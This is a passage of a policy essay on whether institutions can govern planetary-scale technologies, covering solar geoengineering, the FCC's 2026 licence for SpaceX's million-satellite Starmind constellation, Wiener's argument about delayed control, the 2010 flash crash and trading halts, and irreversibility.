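Von Neumann argued that banning dangerous technologies one by one would fail because the sciences are so entangled that, in the long run, only stopping all technological progress would work. Governments had tried hard to keep military science apart from open science, and had succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. Keeping harmful techniques apart from useful ones would be harder, because the separation would have to last and any country that cheated would gain a military advantage. An authority strong enough to enforce the ban worldwide could exist only if the world had already solved its political problems. He also thought people would accept such restraint only after the disasters they feared had happened.

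The point about enforcement is the strongest of these, but it proves less than he thought. States have since set up worldwide controls on ozone-destroying chemicals and nuclear materials without creating a world government. An authority needs only enough power for its own task, which may be small.

Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war, but he doubted that the revulsion against it in 1945 would last once people's memories faded. He saw no alternative but "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He expected new political forms to become necessary but declined to design them, because he thought most first guesses about them would be wrong. This approach is sensible but incomplete, because even a small, correct decision needs somebody with the authority to make it, and his own argument implied that nobody had that authority over technologies on the scale of the Earth.

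His essay looked ahead mainly to 1980, with a few guesses about later decades.

| Subject | Von Neumann's view in 1955 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Might be free, like "unmetered air", in a few decades | Nuclear power supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity in 1980, and still does |
| Turning one element into another | Would become a major industrial process | Reactors, weapons and a small trade in medical and research isotopes |
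| Computers | Would spread to industrial control, logistics and economic planning | They did |
| Nuclear weapons | More countries would acquire the means of destruction | France, China and India had all tested nuclear devices by 1980 |
| World war by 1980 | Declined to predict | None |
| Warming from carbon dioxide | Perhaps one degree Fahrenheit already | Too high for 1955; the world had warmed that much by about 1990 |
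| Climate control | Would probably begin within a few decades, on a vast scale | Cloud seeding, with modest and disputed results |

He was wrong about climate control partly because he believed that science would soon predict the effects of intervention in detail. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that tiny errors in measuring the atmosphere can grow until they ruin a forecast, which limits detailed weather prediction to about two weeks. Scientists can still predict averages over decades, but nobody can use those predictions to steer a particular hurricane.

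Von Neumann was right that someone would try to use weather as a weapon. From 1967 to 1972, the US Air Force seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to lengthen the monsoon and wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. A 1977 treaty prohibits hostile changes to the environment that are widespread, long-lasting or severe, but does not restrict peaceful climate control. Because the treaty bans a use rather than a technique, much of von Neumann's objection to bans does not apply to it.

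### Cooling the planet

Von Neumann observed that people cannot change how much sunlight reaches the Earth but might change how much of it the Earth keeps. He mentioned that dark material spread on polar ice could melt it, and that volcanic dust cools the world by reflecting sunlight. Today's proposals for solar geoengineering, the reflection of sunlight to offset global warming, mostly imitate volcanoes. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it would form droplets that reflect a little sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put roughly 15 million tonnes of the gas into the stratosphere and cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so.

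Aircraft could cool the planet by releasing reflective particles in the stratosphere, at a cost that is low by the standards of government spending. In 2020 the aviation specialist Wake Smith estimated the cost at about $18 billion a year for each degree Celsius of cooling. Around twenty countries spend more than that on their armed forces. No existing aircraft can carry heavy loads to that height, so a government would first have to develop one. In an earlier study, Smith and the economist Gernot Wagner concluded that nobody could keep such a programme secret.

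Countries cut their emissions too little because each pays the full cost of its own cuts but shares the benefit with every other country. The low cost of geoengineering creates the opposite problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman called the "free driver" problem, because the country that wants the most cooling can decide how much everyone gets. Suppose three countries would like the world to be cooler by 0, 0.5 and 1.5 °C. If each can act alone and none can undo what another does, all three get 1.5 °C.

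Cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere would affect countries' weather differently. In 2013 Jim Haywood and colleagues at Britain's Met Office reported that large volcanic eruptions in the northern hemisphere had preceded three of the four driest summers since 1900 in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. In their simulations, spraying only the northern hemisphere caused drought in the Sahel, while spraying only the southern hemisphere brought it more rain. A country could therefore seriously harm people thousands of kilometres away who have no vote in its elections or claim on its courts.

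The political scientist Joshua Horton has argued that fears of a country acting alone are exaggerated, because it would have to keep its aircraft flying for decades while stronger states objected, imposed sanctions or threatened to shoot them down. Such pressure would probably stop most of the twenty countries that could afford the programme, but not the strongest ones, and it replaces legal authority with the threat of force.

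Stopping stratospheric spraying might be more dangerous than starting it. The droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, but carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If spraying had offset one degree of warming and then stopped, most of that degree would return within a decade or so, several times faster than the world is warming now. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that a gap of a few months would do little harm and that any country with spare aircraft could resume the work. Their argument is strongest if several countries own the equipment, but that is also when countries are most likely to disagree about how much to cool the planet.

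Several institutions have made rules on geoengineering before anyone has deployed it. In 2010 the parties to the UN biodiversity convention asked governments to refrain from climate-related geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, apart from small studies. The request is not binding, and the United States is not a party to the convention. Proposals at the UN Environment Assembly failed in 2019 and again in 2024, when governments could not agree even to set up a group of experts. African environment ministers have called for an international agreement not to use the technology. By the end of 2025 no treaty specifically regulated its peaceful use.

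Governments have set conflicting policies. In May 2025 a British government agency announced about £57 million for research that included small outdoor experiments, and in June Florida made it a crime to release substances into the air to alter the weather or the sunlight. Florida's law cannot keep out droplets released elsewhere. Firms can also change jurisdiction easily. Make Sunsets, a tiny American company, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 and moved to Nevada when Mexico announced a ban. Its balloons carry far too little gas to affect the climate, but larger firms are appearing. Stardust, an Israeli-American company, raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own reflective particles, which it says it would release only under contract to governments.

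### A million satellites

Large-scale solar geoengineering is still a proposal, but the other test of von Neumann's argument already has a licence. On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of radio and telecommunications, for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centres. The FCC opened the application to public comment on 4 February. Its notice, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), includes the company's description of the project as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization".

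SpaceX's million-satellite data center constellation would be a very small step toward using the Sun's full output. Each satellite would generate up to 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, so a million would generate up to 250 gigawatts. That is about 1.3% of humanity's power use and less than 10^-15 of the Sun's output. The constellation's power would have to double about 50 times to match the Sun's. It would raise humanity's rating on Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale by less than 0.001.

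By the standards of the computing industry, though, the project is huge. 24 Канал's *Ілону Маску дозволили запустити на орбіту мільйон центрів обробки даних Starmind*, a Ukrainian report on the licence, puts the average computing load at 175 kilowatts per satellite. A million satellites would therefore use over three times the average electricity use of all the world's data centres in 2024, by Nachtrieb and Smith's figure. SpaceX's first design is smaller, with 120 kilowatts of computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk's 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*.

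The number of satellites matters more to other countries than their power. About 15,800 working satellites were in orbit in mid-November, according to Libnanews' *SpaceX* (2026), so a million would be more than 60 times as many. Each would circle the Earth in roughly 100 minutes. Any country's satellites share orbit with everyone else's, so orbit may not provide the extra room that von Neumann thought had run out.

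The FCC approved most of the application on 25 November, under the project's new name, Starmind. The fullest account of the order, DA 26-1273, is *Mỹ cấp phép SpaceX Starmind triển khai một triệu trung tâm* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới. The satellites would normally communicate by laser, and the order lets SpaceX track and command them by radio when the lasers fail. This is narrower than permission to run a million data centres (TechRadar, *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*).

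SpaceX loses the licence if it misses any of four deadlines. The table's last column gives the average number of satellites it would have to add each day if it met each deadline with only the minimum number required and no satellites failed.

| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Added per day since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 137 |
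| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 365 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 |

Operators worldwide launched about 11 satellites a day in 2025. SpaceX originally asked to have no deadlines, but it withdrew that request in October. It told investors in May that it might start launching in 2028.

The most important restriction is that SpaceX must apply to modify the licence and submit a final plan for limiting debris before it launches any satellites above 600 kilometres. The FCC accepted the company's plan for satellites below that altitude. SpaceX would test these in low orbits first and eventually steer them into the atmosphere over the oceans. American rules require satellites that finish their missions below 2,000 kilometres to re-enter the atmosphere within five years. SpaceX wants the option of moving some of its higher satellites to disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun instead,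 but the FCC postponed a decision on that because it lacked information.

Height matters because thin air slows satellites and eventually brings them down, and there is less of it higher up. A typical dead satellite at 550 kilometres comes down within several years, while one at 1,000 kilometres can stay up for many centuries. *Орбита не резиновая* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site, counts 998,240 of the planned satellites at altitudes between 686 and 1,002 kilometres. If that is right, the current licence allows SpaceX to launch fewer than 2,000 satellites, and the headlines about a million were premature.

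### What the FCC declined to consider

The FCC received about 1,500 public comments, according to РБК-Україна's *SpaceX хоче вивести на орбіту мільйон супутників Starmind*. Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society petitioned it to refuse the application. The agency rejected all three petitions, but for very different reasons.

| Concern | The FCC's answer |
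|---|---|
| Radio interference | SpaceX must stop transmitting if it causes interference |
| Too many waivers for an untested technology | The FCC has waived the same rules for other new technologies |
| Crowded orbits | Current rules set no limit on numbers, and one licence is not the place to create one |
| Visible light in telescope images | SpaceX's promise to coordinate with the National Science Foundation is enough |
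| Waste heat in infrared telescope images | Unrelated to radio |
| Rocket exhaust | Outside the FCC's remit; the Federal Aviation Administration handles launches |
| Pollution from satellites burning up | Speculative and without support in the record |
| Whether the cooling would work, the project would pay or a space race would follow | Outside the FCC's remit |

The concern about crowding is hard to dismiss. Daily Sabah's *SpaceX's Starmind* cites Hugh Lewis of the University of Birmingham, who warned that a 1% failure rate could leave thousands of dead satellites in orbit every year. If each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year, and 1% of those is 2,000.

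Some of the matters the FCC left aside are another agency's responsibility, but others have no obvious regulator. The astronomers argued that no other licensing agency could address their concerns, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026). The US government largely agrees that this gap exists. In March 2026, the Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Certification* (2026) listed orbital computing among the activities outside existing legislative authorities.

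Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each country responsible for everything its companies do in space and requires it to authorize and continually supervise them. The treaty does not specify what a government must check before authorizing an activity. A 2025 executive order therefore directed the Commerce Department to propose a way to authorize missions that existing rules do not clearly cover, as TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that favours light regulation, explains in its comments on the proposal.

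Reflect Orbital, a Californian company, wants to sell sunlight after dark. Its first satellite, Earendil-1, is to unfold a mirror 18 metres on each side about 600 kilometres up. Because the Sun is a disc rather than a point, the reflected rays would spread by about half a degree and light a patch of ground nearly six kilometres wide. The light there would be about 80,000 times dimmer than full sunlight, or at best five times as bright as a full Moon. The FCC licensed the satellite in 2026, with conditions on which frequencies it may use and when it may transmit, but no American agency has clear authority over the light it would reflect.

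In July 2026 Brian Babin and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected that new FCC licensing rules exceeded the agency's authority over radio by trying to prevent collisions. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, replied that it had regulated debris since 2004 to protect communications equipment in space, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Defends Satellite Licensing Order* (2026). The FCC's power over the million satellites therefore depends largely on their having backup radios.

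### The dispute over environmental review

The fiercest legal argument is about the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in 1969. The law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them, but it does not forbid any particular decision.

In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's decision to license 7,500 satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, without such a study. The court relied on the FCC's long-standing policy that its licences normally have no significant effect on the environment (Broadband Breakfast, *Court Upholds FCC Approval of Starlink's LEO Launch License*, 2024). Satellite companies then asked for a broader exemption, arguing that space lies outside American territory. The FCC granted it on 30 September 2026 (Jewett, *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and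 More Spectrum*, 2026), eight weeks before it approved Starmind.

TechFreedom (2025) makes a good case that NEPA does not apply in orbit. Congress has explicitly extended criminal and patent law to space, and it could easily have done the same when it passed NEPA in 1969, two years after the Senate approved the Outer Space Treaty. But rockets and burning satellites leave much of their pollution in the atmosphere, as soot and metal, and some of it is above the United States. McKevett's *Between Sky and Space* (2024) therefore focuses on how NEPA applies to the stratosphere. Seventeen state attorneys general raised launch emissions and falling debris with the FCC in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Satellite Operators Urge FCC to Exempt Them From NEPA Review* (2025).

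Researchers at University College London estimated that a million satellites could multiply emissions from launches and re-entries by 70 to 150, and said SpaceX's application did not contain enough information to assess the risk fully. The FCC called the harm from re-entries speculative, which is an unsatisfying answer because an agency would normally find out through an environmental study. The harm may be manageable. *Space launch and reentry environmental concerns are real, but can be mitigated*, in The Space Review, suggests that new rockets such as Starship could fly more often and still do less damage. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, points out in *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals* (2026) that the FCC has never considered the combined effect of all the satellites it licenses. It has threatened to sue, so the courts may order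 a study.

### The case for the approval

Defenders of the FCC can say that it did its job. The National Space Society, which promotes space settlement, argues that the FCC has no expertise in environmental science and warns that courts would probably strike down rules that go beyond the powers Congress has granted. That warning is stronger since 2024, when the Supreme Court stopped requiring judges to defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Letter to Chairman Carr in Support of FCC Report and Order*, Neal (2026) says that the exemption from NEPA leaves the rules on debris and radio exposure in place. An agency that invented powers whenever a project seemed important enough would also threaten good government.

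The project might also do some good. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) presents it as a way to meet surging demand for AI with abundant solar power. Data centres on the ground need land, water and electricity, and in November American voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict them, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* reports that Carr stresses that competitors are also working on orbital computing. China put a computing satellite into orbit in September. Other countries could still have gone ahead if the United States had refused approval, and von Neumann expected bans to fail for much the same reason.

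The licence is also more cautious than its size suggests. SpaceX has to report close approaches and dead satellites every six months, and it needs a further decision before it can use the higher orbits. Collingridge might have approved of starting at lower altitudes, where air drag brings down failed satellites, because mistakes there are easier to correct.

### Where authority runs out

The FCC decided within ten months, less time than American regulators took to set even the fastest of the workplace safety standards mentioned earlier, so slowness was not the problem. Its new rules are meant to make licensing faster still, and they lean towards approving applications that meet set criteria.

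Part of what critics call a failure is a gap in American regulation. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, the American government already has all the authority it needs over SpaceX. Congress could empower an agency to weigh infrared astronomy, re-entry pollution and the total number of American satellites. It has made a political choice not to, and is responsible for the gap in a way that the technology's size does not excuse.

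The mismatch proper begins with everyone else's satellites. Suppose that k countries each license N satellites at the same altitudes. There are about (kN)²/2 pairs that could collide. Each government has authority over both satellites in only N²/2 of those pairs, so together the governments fully control a share of

k(N²/2) / ((kN)²/2) = 1/k.

If two countries have equal numbers of satellites, half of the possible collisions are between satellites regulated by different governments. With five such countries, the share is 80%. Operators can steer their satellites and keep to separate altitudes, so actual collisions may not follow these proportions. But someone has to decide which satellite moves and which operator gets which altitude, and no single regulator has the authority to do so. In 2021 China complained to the UN that its space station had twice had to dodge Starlink satellites. The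 United States replied that there had been no significant risk of a collision.

The obvious candidate to govern satellites is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that grew out of the telegraph union of 1865. Governments register their satellites' frequencies with it and coordinate them to avoid interference. Its radio rules are binding, but they do not cap the number of satellites in low orbit or govern pollution, and the ITU has no formal way to enforce them. *Global Fight Over Who Governs Communications Satellites Heats Up* (Rennó Nunes and Teixeira, 2025) describes how Iran complained in 2022 about smuggled Starlink terminals operating without its permission. After approaching the FCC and several UN bodies without success, Iran took the matter to the ITU's Radio Regulations Board, and in 2023 it got unauthorized satellite services onto the agenda of a future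 conference.

Other countries can refuse to let SpaceX build ground stations or sell its services on their territory, but they cannot stop its satellites from passing overhead. If one of these satellites fell on a house, the United States would be liable even if no one was at fault. For damage in orbit, a claimant has to prove fault, and an operator that burns fuel to avoid a collision gets no automatic compensation. A country without satellites or rockets shares the pollution and the changed night sky but has no formal say in the decision to launch.

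Even so, governments control satellites more firmly than solar geoengineering. Every private satellite is supposed to have a government that authorizes it, supervises it and is liable for any damage it causes. No treaty requires any government to do the same for a company that sprays particles into the stratosphere.

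## When late correction becomes loss of control

Ogburn estimated that American workers' compensation laws arrived about half a century late, but they still worked. The argument's fourth premise requires not just a delay but a point beyond which people cannot bring a technology back under control, however hard they try.

### Wiener's bottle factory

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) argues that people may lose effective control of a machine that works much faster than they can understand it. People control things by feedback, acting, seeing the result and adjusting, so their criticism of such a machine may come long after it could have made a difference, as when a driver brakes after hitting a wall. Wiener therefore rejected the common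 belief that, because a machine puts out only what people put into it, they can always step in and change what it does.

Wiener thought a lack of information could be as disabling as a lack of power. Patients with ataxia may have healthy muscles and still be unable to stand, because their nerves do not carry signals about where their limbs are. In his business example, a bottle factory runs on a program that maximizes production. The owner can switch the factory off at any time, but he does not learn that the bottles are not selling until six months after he should have stopped making them, and the unsold stock bankrupts him.

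The factory makes bottles at a steady rate, so the owner can still stop it as soon as he learns the truth. He cannot recover the money he has lost, but he never loses control of the machine. The danger is different when a problem feeds on itself and grows faster than anyone can correct it. Either irreversible damage or such growth could make the fourth premise true.

Wiener's main evidence was an IBM program that learned to play checkers well enough to beat the man who wrote it. This was a slim basis for a claim about machines in general. But his argument required only that understanding a machine could take people longer than the machine took to do its task. That could be true even if the machine was no cleverer than people and they could eventually understand it.

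### How much delay is too much

A standard equation from the theory of control gives the second danger an exact threshold. It is only an illustration here, since nobody has measured its constants for a government. Let x be the size of a problem, meaning how far something has moved from where a society wants it. Left alone, the problem grows at a rate a. Institutions push back with a strength k in proportion to its size, but they act on information that is D years old:

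dx/dt = a x(t) − k x(t − D).

Without a delay, any k greater than a would shrink the problem. With one, a result that the mathematician N. D. Hayes published in 1950 implies that a suitable k exists only if

aD < 1.

In other words, the delay must be shorter than 1.44 times the period in which the problem doubles.

| Growth of the problem | Where the report has met this rate | Longest delay that still allows control |
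|---|---|---|
| 2.1% a year | world energy use since 1964 | 48 years |
| 3% a year | electricity use | 33 years |
| 15% a year | data-centre capacity | 6.7 years |
| doubling every year | Binder's economy of robot workers | 1.44 years |
| doubling every eight months | Armstrong and Sandberg's machines on Mercury | just under a year |

To see where the threshold comes from, suppose that correction balances growth, so that k equals a and the problem stays the same size. If the problem then starts to grow by 1% a year, institutions react to a figure that is D% too low, and each year their correction falls short by kD% of the problem's size. When kD is more than 1, this shortfall is larger than the 1% growth that caused it, so the problem grows faster still.

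A stronger response does not help, because it relies on the same outdated information. Institutions keep pushing hard after the problem has gone, overcorrect, and then correct that mistake too late as well. If a problem would double every year without a response, and k is 1, a one-year delay lets it peak at 2.1 times its original size, overshoot to −1.4, swing back to about 0.9 and gradually die away. A negative number means overcorrection, such as closing useful factories along with harmful ones. With a two-year delay, the problem climbs to 9, overshoots to about −100 and then comes back past 900. Even with the one-year delay, the problem grows if k is below 0.69, and the swings grow if k is above 1.16.

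Real rule-making is fast enough for some of these growth rates and much too slow for others. American workplace safety standards took more than seven years on average to develop, which is well within the limit at 3% growth but slightly over it at 15%. The Montreal Protocol took two years from the start of formal talks to entry into force, which would be too slow for a problem that doubled every year.

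The threshold helps clarify the vaguest part of the fourth premise, that a gap must stay open "for long enough". At 3% growth, a gap can stay open for decades and still close, but with yearly doubling, a delay of eighteen months is already too long. The catch-up model of institutional lag had no such threshold, because in that model institutions always knew how far behind they were.

A society over the limit has three options. First, it can act on forecasts instead of past events. If forecasters can reliably see two years ahead, a three-year delay does only as much harm as a one-year delay. Even reacting to how fast a problem is growing, as well as to its size, nearly doubles the longest delay the model allows. Collingridge's dilemma limits this option, since forecasts are least reliable when a technology is new. Second, a society can shorten the delay itself. Third, it can lower the growth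 rate, as proposals to slow AI development would do, and halving that rate doubles the time available.

The equation leaves out a lot, including that a government can ban something outright instead of responding in proportion, and that it may stop before it overcorrects a hundredfold. The threshold is best read as a warning about when reacting to past events stops working.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

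Share trading is a good test of these ideas because computers trade much faster than their owners can follow and exchanges keep detailed records. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling over worries about Greek debt. They then dropped another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and shares.

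At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished the sale in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had used several methods and taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

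The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They soon began selling too, largely to one another. Their trades raised the volume, so the mutual fund's program sold faster. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.

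The fall accelerated. The E-Mini lost about 3% in the four minutes before 2:45, or 0.75% a minute, and then 1.7% in 15 seconds, or nearly 7% a minute. If the speed of the fall was growing exponentially, it doubled roughly every 45 seconds, which by Hayes's condition would leave about a minute to react. This is a crude estimate from two numbers, but even if the real time were ten times longer, a committee could not have met.

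The exchange's chairman told the Senate that the price dropped another 12.75 points, more than 1%, in half a second (Duffy, 2010). The drop triggered an automatic five-second pause in trading. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. The pause had interrupted the feedback but had not stopped the mutual fund's program that set it off, which kept selling until about 2:51.

Other automatic pauses did harm. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop trading after a sharp move, so staff could check what was happening. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. Orders then went through at prices as low as a penny and as high as $100,000. That evening the exchanges and an industry regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those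 at 2:40.

Researchers still argue over the cause. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko and colleagues, used records of how each type of trader behaved and concluded that high-frequency traders, who traded as they had on the three previous days, did not cause the crash. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) recounts a rival explanation by the data company Nanex, which blamed delays in price feeds and found that the mutual fund's program did most of its selling after the market had turned. The official figures are consistent with that finding about the program, which had sold only 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45.

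The crash lasted less than half an hour, but regulators took 12 days to publish *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) and nearly five months to publish their final report. This is a clear example of what Wiener meant by criticism that comes too late.

### Price jumps too fast for people

Smaller events of this kind are common. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) argued in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* that markets had entered a phase in which people could no longer intervene. An earlier version of the paper, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), reports 18,520 such events in American share prices from 2006 to 2011, more than ten per trading day. In each, the price moved at least ten times in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% in total, all in under 1.5 seconds.

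For comparison, a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realize that her king is in checkmate. Johnson and colleagues found that the sizes of the price jumps lasting more than a second followed a familiar statistical pattern, which broke down for shorter jumps. They explained the breakdown with a model in which fast programs have to be simple. That leaves few strategies to choose from, so many programs use the same one and move the price together.

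Later studies mostly disputed this explanation. Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 of the jumps, from four especially turbulent months, and traced 68% to orders that are filled from all the offers on one exchange without a check for better prices elsewhere. They blamed American market rules, which protect only the best price on each exchange. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2017) found that in about 60% of 5,529 jumps, a single large order, which a person could have placed, had moved the price by at least half a per cent. However, the data recorded times only to the nearest second, a serious weakness in a study of events this short.

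More precise data support the critics on the main point. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, counted 526 jumps in 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 1,461 in a similar group in 2021. But 444 of the 2021 jumps happened in American Airlines shares on one day, when investors who had bet against certain shares rushed to buy them back. Henrichs and colleagues think most jumps occur when few offers are on the market, so that even an ordinary order can move the price a long way. In such a market, it matters little whether a person or a computer placed the order.

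This makes the jumps weaker evidence of lost control, because a jump caused by one order does not keep growing and leaves nothing to correct by the time anyone notices. Whatever their cause, the jumps still show that people cannot supervise such a market trade by trade.

### Rules that machines apply

Regulators responded to the crash by making the pauses automatic for individual shares. According to the SEC, the first rules took effect on 10 June 2010, and a more precise system began to replace them on 8 April 2013. The first rules came five weeks after the crash and more than three months before the final report. Regulators could act that quickly because price movements trigger the halts, so they did not have to establish the cause of the crash first.

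The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains the present system, Limit Up/Limit Down. For most large companies' shares, computers take the average price over the last five minutes and allow trades only within 5% of it. If that average is $25, nobody can trade the share below $23.75 or above $26.25. When the best offer to sell falls to the lower limit, or the best offer to buy rises to the upper one, traders have 15 seconds to clear that offer. If they do not, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

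In 2025 prices hit these limits 97,195 times and trading paused 10,763 times, compared with 8,787 pauses the year before. So in about nine out of ten cases, trading returned to normal within 15 seconds, without a pause. The committee saw no need to adjust the limits, but its members are the exchanges and an industry regulator, who may judge their own system leniently. We also can't tell from a count of pauses what would have happened without them. Exchanges are extending their hours, but the limits do not yet apply overnight, so people still have to update the automatic rules.

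On 24 August 2015 the system paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares, and the pauses made it harder to work out what those funds were worth.

Other rules halt the whole market. American trading stops temporarily after a 7% fall in the S&P 500 and for the rest of the day after a 20% fall, as Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, the index fell 11.5% by the 8th, according to SIFMA's *Monthly Market Metrics and Trends* (2025). The market stayed open because the index never fell 7% in a single day.

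South Korea's stock exchange halted trading much more often in 2026. On 6 November the country's main share index, the KOSPI, fell more than 8% within minutes of opening, and the exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes. This was the tenth such halt of the year according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), or the 11th according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean market hit by 'Black Friday' as Kospi plunges below 5,000* (2026). The index then recovered slightly and closed down 6%. The halt may have helped, but the government also held an emergency meeting, according to IBTimes Australia's *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*.

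On 23 November, for the second session in a row, a milder rule suspended computerized trading for five minutes, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). By then the index was at less than half its June peak. Investors had changed their minds about how much profit to expect from AI, and a halt can't reverse that. Thailand's exchange also halted trading in March, when the rising price of imported gas caused shares to fall (The Nation Thailand's *SET triggers circuit breaker after 8.01% plunge* (2026)). A halt can interrupt a fall in which selling prompts more selling, but it can only delay a fall that has an outside cause.

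A badly designed trading halt can speed up a market's fall. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and closure for the day after 7%. Once the market had fallen 5%, investors had good reason to sell before a 7% fall closed it. On 7 January the exchanges closed for the day less than half an hour after opening, and the regulator dropped the rule that night.

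Even with these failures, trading is good evidence that slow institutions can sometimes govern fast processes. Legislators and regulators need years to write and revise the rules, but a computer can apply them in milliseconds, so D in the delay equation is tiny for any problem the rules cover. Revision has to keep pace only with changes in how markets fail, which take years.

Markets are an unusually easy case, though. The danger sign is a price, which computers can read instantly. An exchange can stop everyone who trades on it, and stopping does little harm, since most exchanges close every night anyway. Afterwards the authorities can cancel the worst trades. Their 60% cutoff was arbitrary, and an investor who sold at 59% below the earlier price bore the loss, but the market as a whole was working normally again the next day.

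### What people cannot undo

A change is irreversible if people cannot restore what it altered, or replace it with something as good, soon enough to matter to those affected and at a sacrifice they can bear. By this definition, irreversibility comes in degrees and may lessen as technology improves.

Planetary-scale projects differ a great deal in this respect.

| Project | What happens once people stop adding to it | Can they undo it? |
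|---|---|---|
| Waste heat | The air cools within years, the deep ocean over centuries | Mostly, but not lost species or, for thousands of years, melted ice sheets |
| Reflective particles in the stratosphere | They fall out within a year or two | Yes, but the warming they were hiding soon returns |
| Carbon dioxide in the air | Much of the warming lasts for centuries | Only by removing the gas on a huge scale |
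| Dead satellites at 550 kilometres | They come down within several years | Yes |
| Debris at 1,000 kilometres | It can stay up for many centuries, and collisions may add to it | Only by collecting it |
| Self-replicating industry | It keeps growing unless the machines obey an order to stop | Depends on the design |
| Taking Mercury apart | The material stays in orbit around the Sun | No |

Irreversibility can make the limit on delay stricter, because a problem keeps growing until correction begins. If it becomes irreversible at M times its present size, the delay must be shorter than ln(M)/a. When M is less than about 2.7, this limit is tighter than Hayes's. Institutions whose delay falls between the two limits could eventually bring the growth under control, but too late to prevent irreversible damage.

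Four years before they finished dismantling Mercury, Armstrong and Sandberg's machines would have removed only about 2% of it. People who waited for visible damage before objecting would have those four years to persuade others, agree on a decision and stop the machines.

Irreversibility is also a reason to wait, even when a project looks worthwhile on average. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of a gain of 10 and a 40% chance of a loss of 12. Building it now is worth 1.2 on average. If waiting means a loss of 1 but reveals the outcome in advance, waiting is worth 5, because nobody would build the bad version. But if people could undo a failure with a total loss of only 1, building at once would be worth 5.6, which is better than waiting. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in 1974. It favours caution with Mercury and high orbits much more than with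 satellites that fall down by themselves.

Self-replicating industry is the hardest row of the table to judge, because no such industry exists. Living things offer a rough comparison. A landowner in Australia released about two dozen rabbits in 1859, and within some fifty years their descendants had spread across much of the continent. Fences, poison and two deliberately released viruses have cut their numbers, but rabbits can hide in burrows and live without people, and there are still far too many to remove. Smallpox also copied itself, but health workers had wiped it out by 1977, except in laboratories. Their task was easier because smallpox infected only people, produced an obvious rash and had an effective vaccine.

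Engineers could make their machines easier to stop than either. They could build each one to need a part that only a factory on Earth makes, or to stop copying itself unless it regularly receives permission to continue. Unlike a trading halt, which interrupts a market that otherwise keeps running, this would make stopping the default. Engineers would have to build it in before the first machine started work. Market regulators had an advantage in 2010, because they learned what to fix from a crash they could largely undo the same evening.

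## Governing across distances that light takes minutes or years to cross

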